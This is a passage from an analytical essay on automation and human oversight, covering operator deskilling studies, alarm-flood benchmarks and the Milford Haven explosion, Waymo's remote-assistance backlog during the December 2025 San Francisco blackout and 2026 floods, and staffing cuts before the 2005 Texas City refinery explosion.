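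Jamieson and Skraaning also had doubts, based on two decades of realistic simulator studies in which, they said, such models had been little use for predicting how people performed. Their paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), lists experiments on automation going back to 1997, most of them in the laboratory of the Halden reactor project in Norway.

The most direct test of the effect on people who run a plant is an experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power station, with varying degrees of help from a computerized procedure aid. Nothing suggests that the aid used AI. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' awareness of the situation improved as the aid did more. The researchers found no effect on workload or on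 how the crews handled a failure.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong failure, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the computer system kept working. Help from a working system should make a stuck valve easier to deal with, and the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when that help disappears or is wrong. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which recorded whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

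The objection about the valve is hard to answer. Wickens and colleagues also noted that each condition had only eight crews, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and that the crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. But these points don't strengthen the original evidence, which still comes mainly from students who trained for a few hours. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

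A simulator session also cannot show what happens to an operator who has monitored the same plant for ten years. Nuclear crews may be a particularly favourable case, because they train regularly in simulators. Researchers have found that attention declines over time in industrial process control and semi-automated train driving, which at least suggests that the half-hour limit applies outside the laboratory. There is no comparable study of lasting skill loss in refinery or grid operators, and the best evidence comes from flying and medicine.

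### Which skills pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with different amounts of automation. In the most demanding condition, they flew by hand without the flight director, a display that shows a pilot where to steer. The researchers introduced failures, graded the flying and asked the pilots about their thoughts during the session.

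According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more difficulty with mental tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the weak points as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Casner told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills tend to last, like riding a bicycle, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. Automation also made pilots' minds wander more.

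This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected operators' manual timing to get worse as well. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (2014), by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, is closer to her view. In the study, 57 Airbus pilots with very different amounts of practice flew a 45-minute approach and landing using only basic instruments. Practice and training significantly affected how well they flew.

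The two studies may have used different standards. In the results that the Flight Safety Foundation reproduces, Casner's team counted tasks with at least one operationally significant error, such as a large departure from the planned speed or altitude. Haslbeck's team recorded flight data continuously. A pilot could fly less smoothly than before and still stay within safe limits. If so, Bainbridge was right that fine timing fades, but it may not fade enough to matter on most flights.

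Neither study tested the same pilots years earlier, so neither directly measured a loss of skill. Some of Casner's pilots may never have been good at diagnosing an instrument failure. Still, the difference between hand skills and thinking skills agrees with older research on flying, and it is worrying for control rooms. A board operator can set a valve by typing a number, so most of the difficulty is in knowing which valve to move, how far and when. That is much closer to the thinking skills that gave the pilots trouble.

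### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling, the loss of a skill, comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use this examination to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, comparing those done before their clinics began using such software routinely with those done after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as Margondai and colleagues report.

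That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth. In 1,000 examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients. If the doctors' loss of skill caused the whole fall, routine use of AI did considerable damage fairly quickly.

But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Suppose doctors find them in 40% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients. If the share of high-risk patients fell by 20 percentage points, the detection rate would fall by six points even if doctors performed as well as before. A shift that large would be easy to notice, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

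The study also covered only 19 doctors, so a few of them could have strongly influenced the result. It did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they do most of the looking. Hurried examinations could lower the detection rate without any loss of skill. Even if the doctors did look less carefully because they had grown used to the software's help, this might be a lapse of attention that would disappear after a week without the software.

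Critics also point out that two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which they see as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is reasonable, though a small study can easily miss a real fall in a rarer finding. An earlier randomised trial of similar software found that it did not help doctors detect more adenomas. Doctors could still come to rely on a tool that does not help them, but this result complicates the idea that the software first helps doctors and then makes them dependent.

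The study is a good reason to check for deskilling wherever AI does part of a skilled job, but weak evidence for how large the effect is. A better test would randomly choose some doctors to stop using the software for several months and follow the others over the same period. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that early studies of generative AI have measured short-term effects on reasoning and memory, but have not established a lasting decline once people lose the assistance.

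Not every aid weakens its user's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. However, students with calculators still decide what to calculate, and their teachers keep setting problems. An operator whose automation selects and carries out the response does not get practice from making such decisions or from working through set problems.

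### What the organisation loses

The first people to monitor a newly automated plant have usually run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that such plants relied on these people's skills, which later operators could not be expected to have. Operators who join after automation have no such skills to lose, so a study that measures only skill decline would miss the problem.

The experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down, for example that one valve sticks in cold weather or that a certain reading drifts after a start-up. They learned this by controlling the plant and seeing how it responded. Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures cannot cover every situation. Companies therefore rely on operators to fill the gaps, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to provide intelligence.

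A company can lose this knowledge slowly enough not to notice. Suppose a plant automates a task, and 10% of its operators leave each year, whether for retirement or another job. Newcomers who have never done the task by hand replace them. If each shift has three operators and people leave and join crews at random, the plant changes like this:

| Years after automation | Operators who have done the task by hand | Shifts on which nobody has |
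|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 7% |
| 10 | 35% | 28% |
| 15 | 21% | 50% |

The company could delay this by putting one experienced person on every shift. But these figures count everyone who has ever done the task, including people who last did it 15 years ago. The oldest staff, who probably know the most, also tend to leave first. The Yokkaichi plant cannot easily replace the operators who set the two valves by hand before 2022.

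Automation can also remove the work through which beginners become experts. Holding a level steady or finding out why a reading has drifted is a good job for a junior operator, because it is manageable and mistakes usually do little harm. Companies also find this kind of job the easiest to automate. The junior then watches until something serious happens and calls a senior colleague. Bainbridge saw that the senior colleague cannot take over either without having practised.

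*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same argument to AI agents. It warns that people who hand over a task while they are still learning it may never develop the skills to supervise the agent. Its examples include software developers who become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review. AI agents could weaken people's skills more than ordinary industrial automation does, because they can also do some of the diagnosis and planning that conventional controllers left to people.

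All of this is argument, and neither Bainbridge nor Mitchell and colleagues measured how much a plant loses. The old training route also had limits. Suppose a fault occurs once in 20 years and five crews share the shifts. An operator who works there for ten years has about a one-in-ten chance of being on duty when it happens. Most operators would therefore have no experience of that fault even in a fully manual plant, while a simulator could give it to all of them in an afternoon. The old route was much better at teaching how the plant normally behaves.

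### How much practice preserves a skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time during every shift. Fifteen minutes in each of 150 shifts would give an operator more than 37 hours of practice a year, compared with 16 hours from two eight-hour days in a simulator. Some operators have apparently practiced this way without permission. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual.

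Parasuraman and colleagues provide a little evidence that frequent switching does no harm. In a separate experiment, people did flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, had a computer take over one of the tasks for ten minutes, and then did everything by hand again. They did not perform significantly worse after the automated period than before it. But ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade, so the result doesn't show what happens to operators when a controller runs for months between interruptions.

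Manual control on an ordinary day also teaches operators only how the process normally behaves. They need a simulator to learn to handle faults, though not always an expensive one. Bainbridge thought a very basic simulator could teach how a process generally responds, and that simple pictures of a control panel could teach people to recognise some faults. Operators need a simulator whose readings change over time if they have to spot a fault from those changes, and a highly realistic one if they have to react quickly and accurately.

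Learning to recognise known faults is not enough to prepare an operator for an unknown one, and trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems with the information available. The studies of pilots also support this approach. If hand skills last fairly well but diagnostic skills do not, a company with limited training time should spend most of it on unfamiliar faults and require operators to explain what is wrong before they touch anything.

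Training is much less promising as a cure for inattention, given what Parasuraman and Manzey found about experts. Less consistent automation would probably keep operators more alert, as it did in the 1992 experiment, but a company could hardly justify causing failures for this purpose. Bainbridge also warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often. Giving operators real decisions to make during the shift seems better, because they would then have a reason to follow what the plant is doing.

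No study described here shows how many hours of practice are enough. Haslbeck's team compared pilots with more and less practice, but pilots who practice more may also differ in other ways. A company could test this by randomly assigning its operators to monthly, quarterly or yearly sessions, then giving them the same unfamiliar fault after a year. Older research on flying found that pilots became much worse at recalling procedures and making mental calculations after a few months without practice. If plant operators are similar, a yearly session would leave them out of practice for most of the year.

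## What happens when alarms and requests arrive faster than staff can handle them

Practice can preserve operators' skills, but it doesn't give them more time during an upset. If a plant produces ten alarms a minute and each takes half a minute to read, check and act on, five excellent operators would only just keep up, and one would fall further behind every minute. The same arithmetic applies to the remote staff who help driverless vehicles. A vehicle that gets no answer usually stands still in the road, but an industrial process keeps changing while an alarm goes unanswered.

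### How one fault sets off many alarms

ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Siemens (2021), which sells control systems, concludes that a company should not set up an alarm that the operator doesn't need to respond to. But individually useful alarms can overwhelm an operator when they arrive together.

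Suppose a pump that sends cooling water to six coolers stops. Its own alarm sounds, followed by one for low flow and one for low pressure. The temperature then rises at all six coolers, and each has a "high" alarm and a "very high" alarm, which adds 12. If three distillation columns that depend on the coolers then each exceed their pressure and level limits, six more alarms bring the total to 21. Only the first alarm points to the cause, and newer ones may have pushed it off the screen before the operator reads it.

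A single instrument can also cause a flood of alarms. If a reading hovers around its limit and crosses it every 20 seconds, it sets off 30 alarms in ten minutes. Engineers call this chattering. Without using AI, they can usually stop it by requiring the reading to fall well below the limit before the alarm can sound again, and they can also program a low-flow alarm to stay silent when its pump is off.

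### The benchmarks for alarm rates

The usual alarm benchmarks come from ISA-18.2 and from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, uses both to quantify an alarm flood. For example, a flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

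Emerson, another supplier of control systems, lists typical targets for each operator, along with the levels at which a company should act.

| Measure for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | 1–2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms in a day | Under 288 | More than 432 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | More than 5% |
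| Share of alarms that are high priority | About 5% | More than 15% |
| Alarms still active after 24 hours | Under 5 | More than 5 |

EEMUA 191 is stricter about normal running. According to ABB, it recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

These figures are rules of thumb. Chemical Engineering explains that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. Another article in Chemical Engineering warns that an operator may be able to handle ten alarms in ten minutes, but only briefly and only if the alarms are simple.

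A plant can meet the targets and still have alarm floods. A week contains 1,008 ten-minute periods, so an operator could face floods in ten of them and the plant would still be just under 1%. An average is even less informative, because 200 alarms in a day looks acceptable even if 150 arrive in one hour. A company that wants to know whether its operators could cope with an emergency should look at the worst ten minutes of its last few upsets.

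Many plants are far from meeting even the target averages. *Chemical Engineering* reports that thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry. At 3,000 a day, an alarm sounds every 29 seconds around the clock, about ten times the target rate. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191 may require a company to cut its alarms to a tenth of their current number. It adds that companies struggle to do this and still keep operators aware of what the plant is doing. Choosing which alarms to remove is hard because one that is useless in 99 out of 100 upsets may be the only early sign of trouble in the other.

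### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and injured 26 people, none of them seriously. A thunderstorm that morning had disturbed the plant, and operators spent about five hours trying to stabilize it. Meanwhile, liquid built up in one of the columns because its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Hydrocarbons eventually overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and about 20 tonnes escaped through a broken pipe.

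HSE's investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on them. Even if they split the alarms equally, each faced about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the current threshold for an alarm flood. At half a minute per alarm, they had almost 138 minutes of work to do and 22 minutes between them to do it.

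HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several problems, along with displays that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. An overview might have helped more than a shorter alarm list. An operator who sees liquid building up behind a valve marked "open" has good reason to doubt that the valve is really open, but only if both are visible together.

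The operators had a much better chance of finding the shut valve earlier in the five hours, when fewer alarms were coming in, than in the last 11 minutes. They needed to understand the plant before the alarm flood began or, failing that, to have a clear rule for when to stop diagnosing and shut it down. Companies that use Milford Haven as an argument for faster alarm handling may therefore be drawing the wrong lesson.

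### Whether AI can make a flood manageable

AI software can group alarms that usually occur together, match a flood of alarms to earlier floods, or summarise it in a few sentences. If a tool had reduced the 275 alarms at Milford Haven to ten groups, the operators would have had more than two minutes of combined working time for each group, instead of less than five seconds for each alarm.

However, no published trial appears to have shown that working operators handle an alarm flood better with such a tool. Researchers have mostly run recorded or simulated floods through the software and counted how often it recognised the pattern. These tests are necessary, but they don't involve operators. Honeywell's trial at the Port Arthur refinery measured how early the software predicted trouble, not whether operators then made better decisions. Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear simulator experiment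 did involve working crews, but it tested a procedure aid, not an alarm tool.

A tool that is nearly always right could still hide an important alarm. If it puts 98% of alarms in the correct group, it misplaces five or six in a flood of 275. An operator with the full list might overlook those alarms anyway, so the tool could be an improvement. But automation bias may lead the operator to stop looking for alarms the tool leaves out. The tool is also likely to perform worst when the operator most needs help, in an upset unlike any in its training data.

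A useful trial would put working crews through the same simulated alarm floods with and without the tool, and the tool would give a wrong or incomplete summary in some of them. The researchers would measure how long each crew took to find the fault and how often a bad summary led a crew away from it. Until somebody runs such a trial, fixing chattering sensors and silencing redundant alarms is a safer way to spend money, because an engineer can check in advance what each rule will do.

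### One person and many machines

Driverless vehicles produce requests instead of alarms. Software drives the vehicle most of the time, and when it can't decide what to do, it sends a question to a person at a remote centre. The number of machines that one person can look after in this way is called the fan-out:

Fan-out = (time a machine runs alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

The one added at the end is the machine that the person is helping at that moment.

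Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles on the road, and each runs alone for 119 minutes and then needs one minute of help. The fan-out, or the number of vehicles one person can handle, is 119 ÷ 1 + 1, or 120, so the company needs 1,000 ÷ 120, or about 8.3 staff. If it puts 12 on duty, requests take up 69% of their working time, a share called their utilisation. If requests arrive at random, a vehicle waits only about three seconds on average for help.

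Then a blackout knocks out the traffic lights, and each vehicle drives for only 29 minutes between requests. The fan-out drops to 30, so 12 staff can support 360 vehicles. They answer 12 requests a minute, so helping all 1,000 vehicles once takes about 83 minutes. Each vehicle spends 29 of those minutes driving, one being helped and about 53 waiting. At any moment, about 640 vehicles are stopped, waiting for help.

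| | Ordinary day | Blackout | Blackout, with answers taking two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a vehicle runs alone | 119 | 29 | 29 |
| Fan-out | 120 | 30 | 15.5 |
| Vehicles that 12 staff can sustain | 1,440 | 360 | 186 |
| Vehicles waiting, out of 1,000 | Almost none | About 640 | About 814 |
| Average wait | 3 seconds | 53 minutes | 2 hours 16 minutes |

The last column may be more realistic, since a dark and crowded junction is harder to judge than an ordinary one. If staff spend two minutes on each answer, the wait more than doubles.

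The backlog would build to this size gradually. About 410 vehicles would be waiting after the first half-hour, and the number would then grow more slowly because stuck vehicles send no new requests. The company therefore has some time to act if somebody is watching the queue. It could bring in 22 more staff, for a total of 34, or take about 640 vehicles off the road while they can still drive. Parking vehicles is probably faster, because few companies have 22 trained people on standby.

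The company could not have learned of this risk from ordinary days. When 1,000 vehicles run into trouble independently, about eight requests arrive in a typical minute. A minute with 20 would occur by chance about once in 40 hours, and a minute with 33, the rate at the start of the blackout, about once in 20,000 years. The blackout produces that rate immediately because it gives every vehicle the same problem. This is the remote-staff version of a common-cause failure, and spare capacity that is generous for independent requests can be almost useless against it.

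### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Something like this happened to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, when a blackout cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles use AI to drive. The blackout began with a fire at a substation belonging to PG&E, the local utility, and nothing suggests that AI caused the fire.

Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, they also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote employee advises the vehicle on the safest action but does not take control. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation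 requests created a backlog and delayed the replies.

In a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, Waymo said that some traffic lights went out as early as noon and that its vehicles operated without notable trouble for about five hours (Waymo, 2026). At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking vehicles or calling them back to its depots.

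Waymo did not explain why the requests surged at 5 p.m., hours after the lights went out. The sun set around then, which could have made dark junctions harder for the software to judge. Traffic was also getting worse, and the vehicles may have been sending requests for other reasons.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the vehicle could not proceed without outside help, an average of about two stops per vehicle. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.

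More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that there were 62 retrievals, mostly by roadside crews or tow trucks, while SFCTA counts at least 63. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. It has not published how long the stops lasted. Even if each lasted only two minutes, they would add up to 53 hours of standing vehicles.

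### How many people were answering

KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote staff for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. If all 70 were on duty at once, each would have looked after about 43 vehicles. If 70 was the whole workforce and each person worked 40 hours a week, only about 17 would have been on duty at a time, with about 180 vehicles each. These estimates call for some caution because, according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at a hearing to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

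Whether 70 or 17 people were on duty matters for explaining the backlog. Over 11 hours, 7,000 crossings is an average of 11 a minute. If each answer took a minute, 70 people could have confirmed every crossing and still had most of their time free. Even if half the crossings fell within a single hour, 70 people could have handled the resulting 58 requests a minute, though they would have been busy. Seventeen people would have quickly fallen behind at that rate. So if 70 people were on duty, either the answers took much longer than a minute, or the vehicles sent many requests that had nothing to do with crossing a dark signal. Waymo could settle this by publishing the number of requests and staff on duty for each hour.

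At the city's hearing on 2 March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to some of the remote staff working in the Philippines. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, replied that their location had no effect on the outage. He may well be right, since requests can wait just as long when busy staff are in California.

### What the delays did to emergency crews

Driverless vehicles that were waiting for an answer blocked people with urgent work to do. The fullest account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. It identifies 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

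Three of the Waymo incidents directly affected the fire department. At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation had to spend time moving a Waymo that was in the way. This was well before the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote staff doesn't explain every case. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. The second crew heading to a fire in Chinatown found another Waymo across Grant Avenue, although the first crew sent to that fire had reached it within four minutes. SFMTA does not say whether the delays harmed anyone.

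Emergency dispatchers then had to wait in a second queue when they called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. They made 31 calls and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The blackout increased the work of both Waymo's staff and the dispatchers, who received 3,978 emergency calls that day, about 40% more than usual.

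Waymo knows of two vehicles that emergency crews moved by hand, but SFMTA found at least four. The city's count of 42 incidents is probably too low, because busy staff did not report everything. However, people may be more likely to report a stalled taxi during a blackout than on an ordinary Saturday, so the comparison with the previous week may exaggerate the increase.

### Whether better preparation would have helped

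Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed with Waymo's description of the blackout as a novel challenge and saw a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). The timeline supports him, since the cars drove through dark junctions for five hours and Waymo then took almost an hour after requests surged to suspend the service. In the invented example, most of the backlog builds up within the first hour.

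Waymo's hotline had already failed during an emergency six months before the blackout. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times on 8 June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo has since made two changes that fit the problem well. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context so that they send fewer requests. In terms of fan-out, each vehicle runs alone for longer. Waymo's representatives told the hearing that the company had also improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

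The risk of sending fewer requests is hard to judge from outside because Waymo has not published how often its remote staff overrule the software. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was small. If staff almost never disagreed with the vehicle, dropping the checks would make little difference. But if they stopped a bad decision once in 1,000 crossings, removing every check on a day like 20 December would let through about seven bad decisions.

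California has concentrated on the hotline. From July 2026, its law AB 1777 requires companies to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds. The average hotline call on 20 December lasted about five minutes. A company can meet the rule by hiring people to answer the phone, but a faster answer won't clear the road if those people cannot move the vehicle. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, argues more broadly for regulating remote assistance itself.

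San Francisco's emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo to feed the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, which would keep vehicles away from a fire without anyone having to answer a call. Waymo's representative said he could not commit to this at the hearing. It is probably the most useful measure discussed there for emergency crews, because it would still work when all the remote staff are busy.

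### The floods of 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because their software might slow down for standing water on faster roads but still drive into it.

The first remedies were not enough. Later that month, a journalist in Atlanta got stuck three times in one Waymo ride. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports her account that a remote agent had to reverse the car out of trouble twice, and that the app at first predicted a 54-minute wait for roadside help. Waymo said the street had flooded before the weather service issued its warning. The company suspended service in six US cities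 that week, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and at least five Waymos got stuck. One passenger waited while the company's staff tried for half an hour to move her car, and they eventually got it into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had already reduced the number of vehicles on the road that morning and suspended service shortly after 11 a.m.

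The floods stranded five vehicles, far fewer than the hundreds involved in the blackout, and there is no report of a comparable backlog. The main problem in the floods seems to have been that the software misjudged water. But a difficult rescue that lasts half an hour takes as much staff time as 30 one-minute confirmations, so a flood that traps 50 cars could overload a remote team even if every other vehicle drives perfectly.

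The software change after the blackout was also specific to dark traffic signals and does not help vehicles deal with deep water. Waymo has not published how long vehicles waited for remote staff during the 2026 floods, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its improved staffing could handle another surge in requests.

Waymo acted earlier when the next storm approached. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after discussing the forecast with the city for several days. Taking vehicles off the road in advance is the most dependable way to keep requests within what the staff can handle, but it requires a forecast, and there was none for the December blackout.

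### How people behave when they cannot keep up

The psychologist James Miller described in 1960 how people respond when information arrives faster than they can process it. They let work queue up, skip some of it, make more mistakes, or deal only with what seems most important. Some give up altogether. These responses are often sensible at first, but they can become dangerous if nobody has decided in advance which work can wait.

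Delay is the most visible result of overload. Most office requests can safely wait, but delay does more harm when urgent and trivial requests share a queue, because an ambulance crew may have to wait behind a routine question about a traffic light. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a triage system, which should let staff take urgent requests first. Triage also takes time, because a person or program has to sort each request before anyone answers it.

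People under pressure also skip the parts of a job that seem least urgent. During the blackout, San Francisco's transit controllers reported incidents aloud but did not record them all, because they put running the service first. This was reasonable, but it left the city with poor evidence for planning its response to the next emergency. In a control room, the skipped task might be comparing two instruments or telling a colleague about a change. Skipping it saves a minute and usually causes no harm, so operators may keep doing so after the emergency is over.

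Operators' attention also narrows under overload, so someone struggling to keep one reading within limits may stop looking at the rest of the plant. The attempts to keep the unit running at Milford Haven fit this pattern, although HSE's summary does not establish why the operators persisted. Companies can reduce the risk by assigning one person to watch the whole plant without having to answer alarms. Long shifts make narrowed attention more likely because tired people have less spare mental capacity.

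Operators may also stop paying attention to alarms. ABB warns that in extreme cases they more or less ignore the whole alarm system. If 95 alarms in 100 need no response, silencing one without reading it is usually harmless, and each time nothing goes wrong, operators are more tempted to do it again.

Approving requests without reading them is a similar habit, and AI is likely to make it more common because AI systems can produce requests faster than people can examine them. Suppose an employee receives 180 requests an hour, or one every 20 seconds, and needs 45 seconds to check each properly. The employee cannot check them all, but can click "approve" on each in five seconds. If one request in 500 is dangerous, an employee who approves everything will let a dangerous one through about every three hours and may see no sign of trouble before then. Meanwhile, the company's figures will show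 a short queue and fast response times.

There is no evidence that Waymo's staff did this during the blackout. The long waits suggest that they kept checking requests, or at least that approving them did not clear the queue. A company could test whether its staff read what they approve by mixing in some requests that they should reject, and not acting on these even if staff approve them. Airports similarly test X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of harmless bags. If one in every 50 requests were a test, the employee in the example would get one about every 17 minutes.

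## What happens when staff are cut or moved off site

Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout came from a sudden rise in requests. A company can create the same shortage of staff by cutting the number of people who handle requests. The cut can look harmless for years because the remaining staff can keep up on ordinary days.

A plant might have four operators on each shift. Normal running takes 40% of their time, equivalent to 1.6 operators. An emergency needs all four, but it lasts eight hours and happens about once in ten years, so the average workload over the decade is only 1.6002 operators. A manager who goes by the average will conclude that two people can do the job with time to spare.

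If a plant has an emergency once every ten years on average, it has about a 61% chance of getting through the next five years without one, while the company saves on wages every year. The manager may also have left before an emergency happens. BP's refinery in Texas City had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. If each manager stays a year, only about one in ten will face an emergency that tests whether the crew is large enough.

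### Texas City: three units and one board operator

The 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, which did not involve AI, followed a decade of pressure to reduce staff. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) traces the pressure to 1994, when Amoco, then the refinery's owner, compared its staffing with industry benchmarks. Amoco concluded that an 18% staffing cut at Texas City and a second refinery would save $22–33 million. The cut would leave enough people for normal operation but none to cover absences or emergency shutdowns.

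BP merged with Amoco in early 1999. That year it cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly 25% and combined two board operators' jobs into one. In 2001, managers added a newly built third unit to the same job.

According to BP's assessment, running all three units steadily took up about 10.5 hours of the operator's 12-hour shift, or 52.5 minutes an hour. If the units needed equal attention, each took 17.5 minutes an hour. The two that kept running on the day of the explosion would then have taken 35 minutes, leaving 25 for starting up the third. The CSB cites a study in which workload more than doubled during upsets. If the third unit's workload only doubled during startup, it would have needed 35 minutes an hour, ten more than the operator had.

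Managers had received several warnings. A 1999 review recommended a second board operator for the critical stages of start-ups and shutdowns, and a 2001 review required two for any planned start-up. The refinery never applied this requirement to the section that exploded. In November 2004 an experienced supervisor emailed managers that two board operators were needed to run the three units safely, particularly during upsets.

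In nine of 19 earlier start-ups that the CSB examined, the pressure in the column rose quickly past 40 pounds per square inch, about the point at which its relief valves opened. The smaller crew had still seemed to manage. Engineers and supervisors said they did not know how far earlier start-ups had departed from the procedure, although the refinery's computers had recorded the data.

### The crew on 23 March 2005

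The day shift was short of experienced operators, although it looked large enough, with a board operator, five outside operators and two supervisors. Two of the outside operators were trainees, and a third had worked in the unit for only seven months. The lead operator knew the control board well but was busy organising contractors and training the two trainees. Two more people with the right experience were working at a neighbouring unit, where they earned more.

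Only one of the two supervisors had experience of the unit, 20 years of it, and he left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency. Nobody with the right knowledge replaced him, although BP's guidelines called for experienced help during start-ups. He spoke to the lead operator at 1:11 p.m., nine minutes before the explosion, and suggested opening a bypass valve to relieve the pressure. They did not discuss whether the column was too full.

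The crew was also tired. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days, and three experienced colleagues had done so for 31, 33 and 37 days. He said he slept five to six hours a night, about an hour and a half less than usual. The CSB multiplied that shortfall by 29 days to get a sleep debt of 43.5 hours. A month of such shifts would tire almost anyone, but the figure is crude because it depends on his own estimate and assumes that lost hours add up.

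From 9:51 a.m. until 12:59 p.m., liquid entered the column and almost none flowed out to storage. The pressure jumped several times, and each time the operators brought it down without finding out why it had risen. The CSB regards this fixation on a symptom as typical of fatigue. Rested people do it too, so the behavior doesn't prove that fatigue was responsible.

The CSB lists staffing among the root causes because managers did not provide experienced, technically trained support for the start-up, and did not take proper account of human factors in training, staffing and work schedules. Other root causes include the BP board's weak oversight and the lack of automatic protection against a high liquid level. The CSB lists the failure to repair faulty instruments and the placing of occupied trailers too close to the unit as contributing causes. It also considers fatigue a likely contributing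 factor.

A second board operator would probably have helped but might not have prevented the explosion, because both operators would have seen the same false level reading. They could have discovered the error by comparing the flow into the column with the flow out, but the control system showed the two on different screens, and BP had not taught its operators why that comparison mattered. An automatic shut-off would have worked regardless of how many people were on duty.

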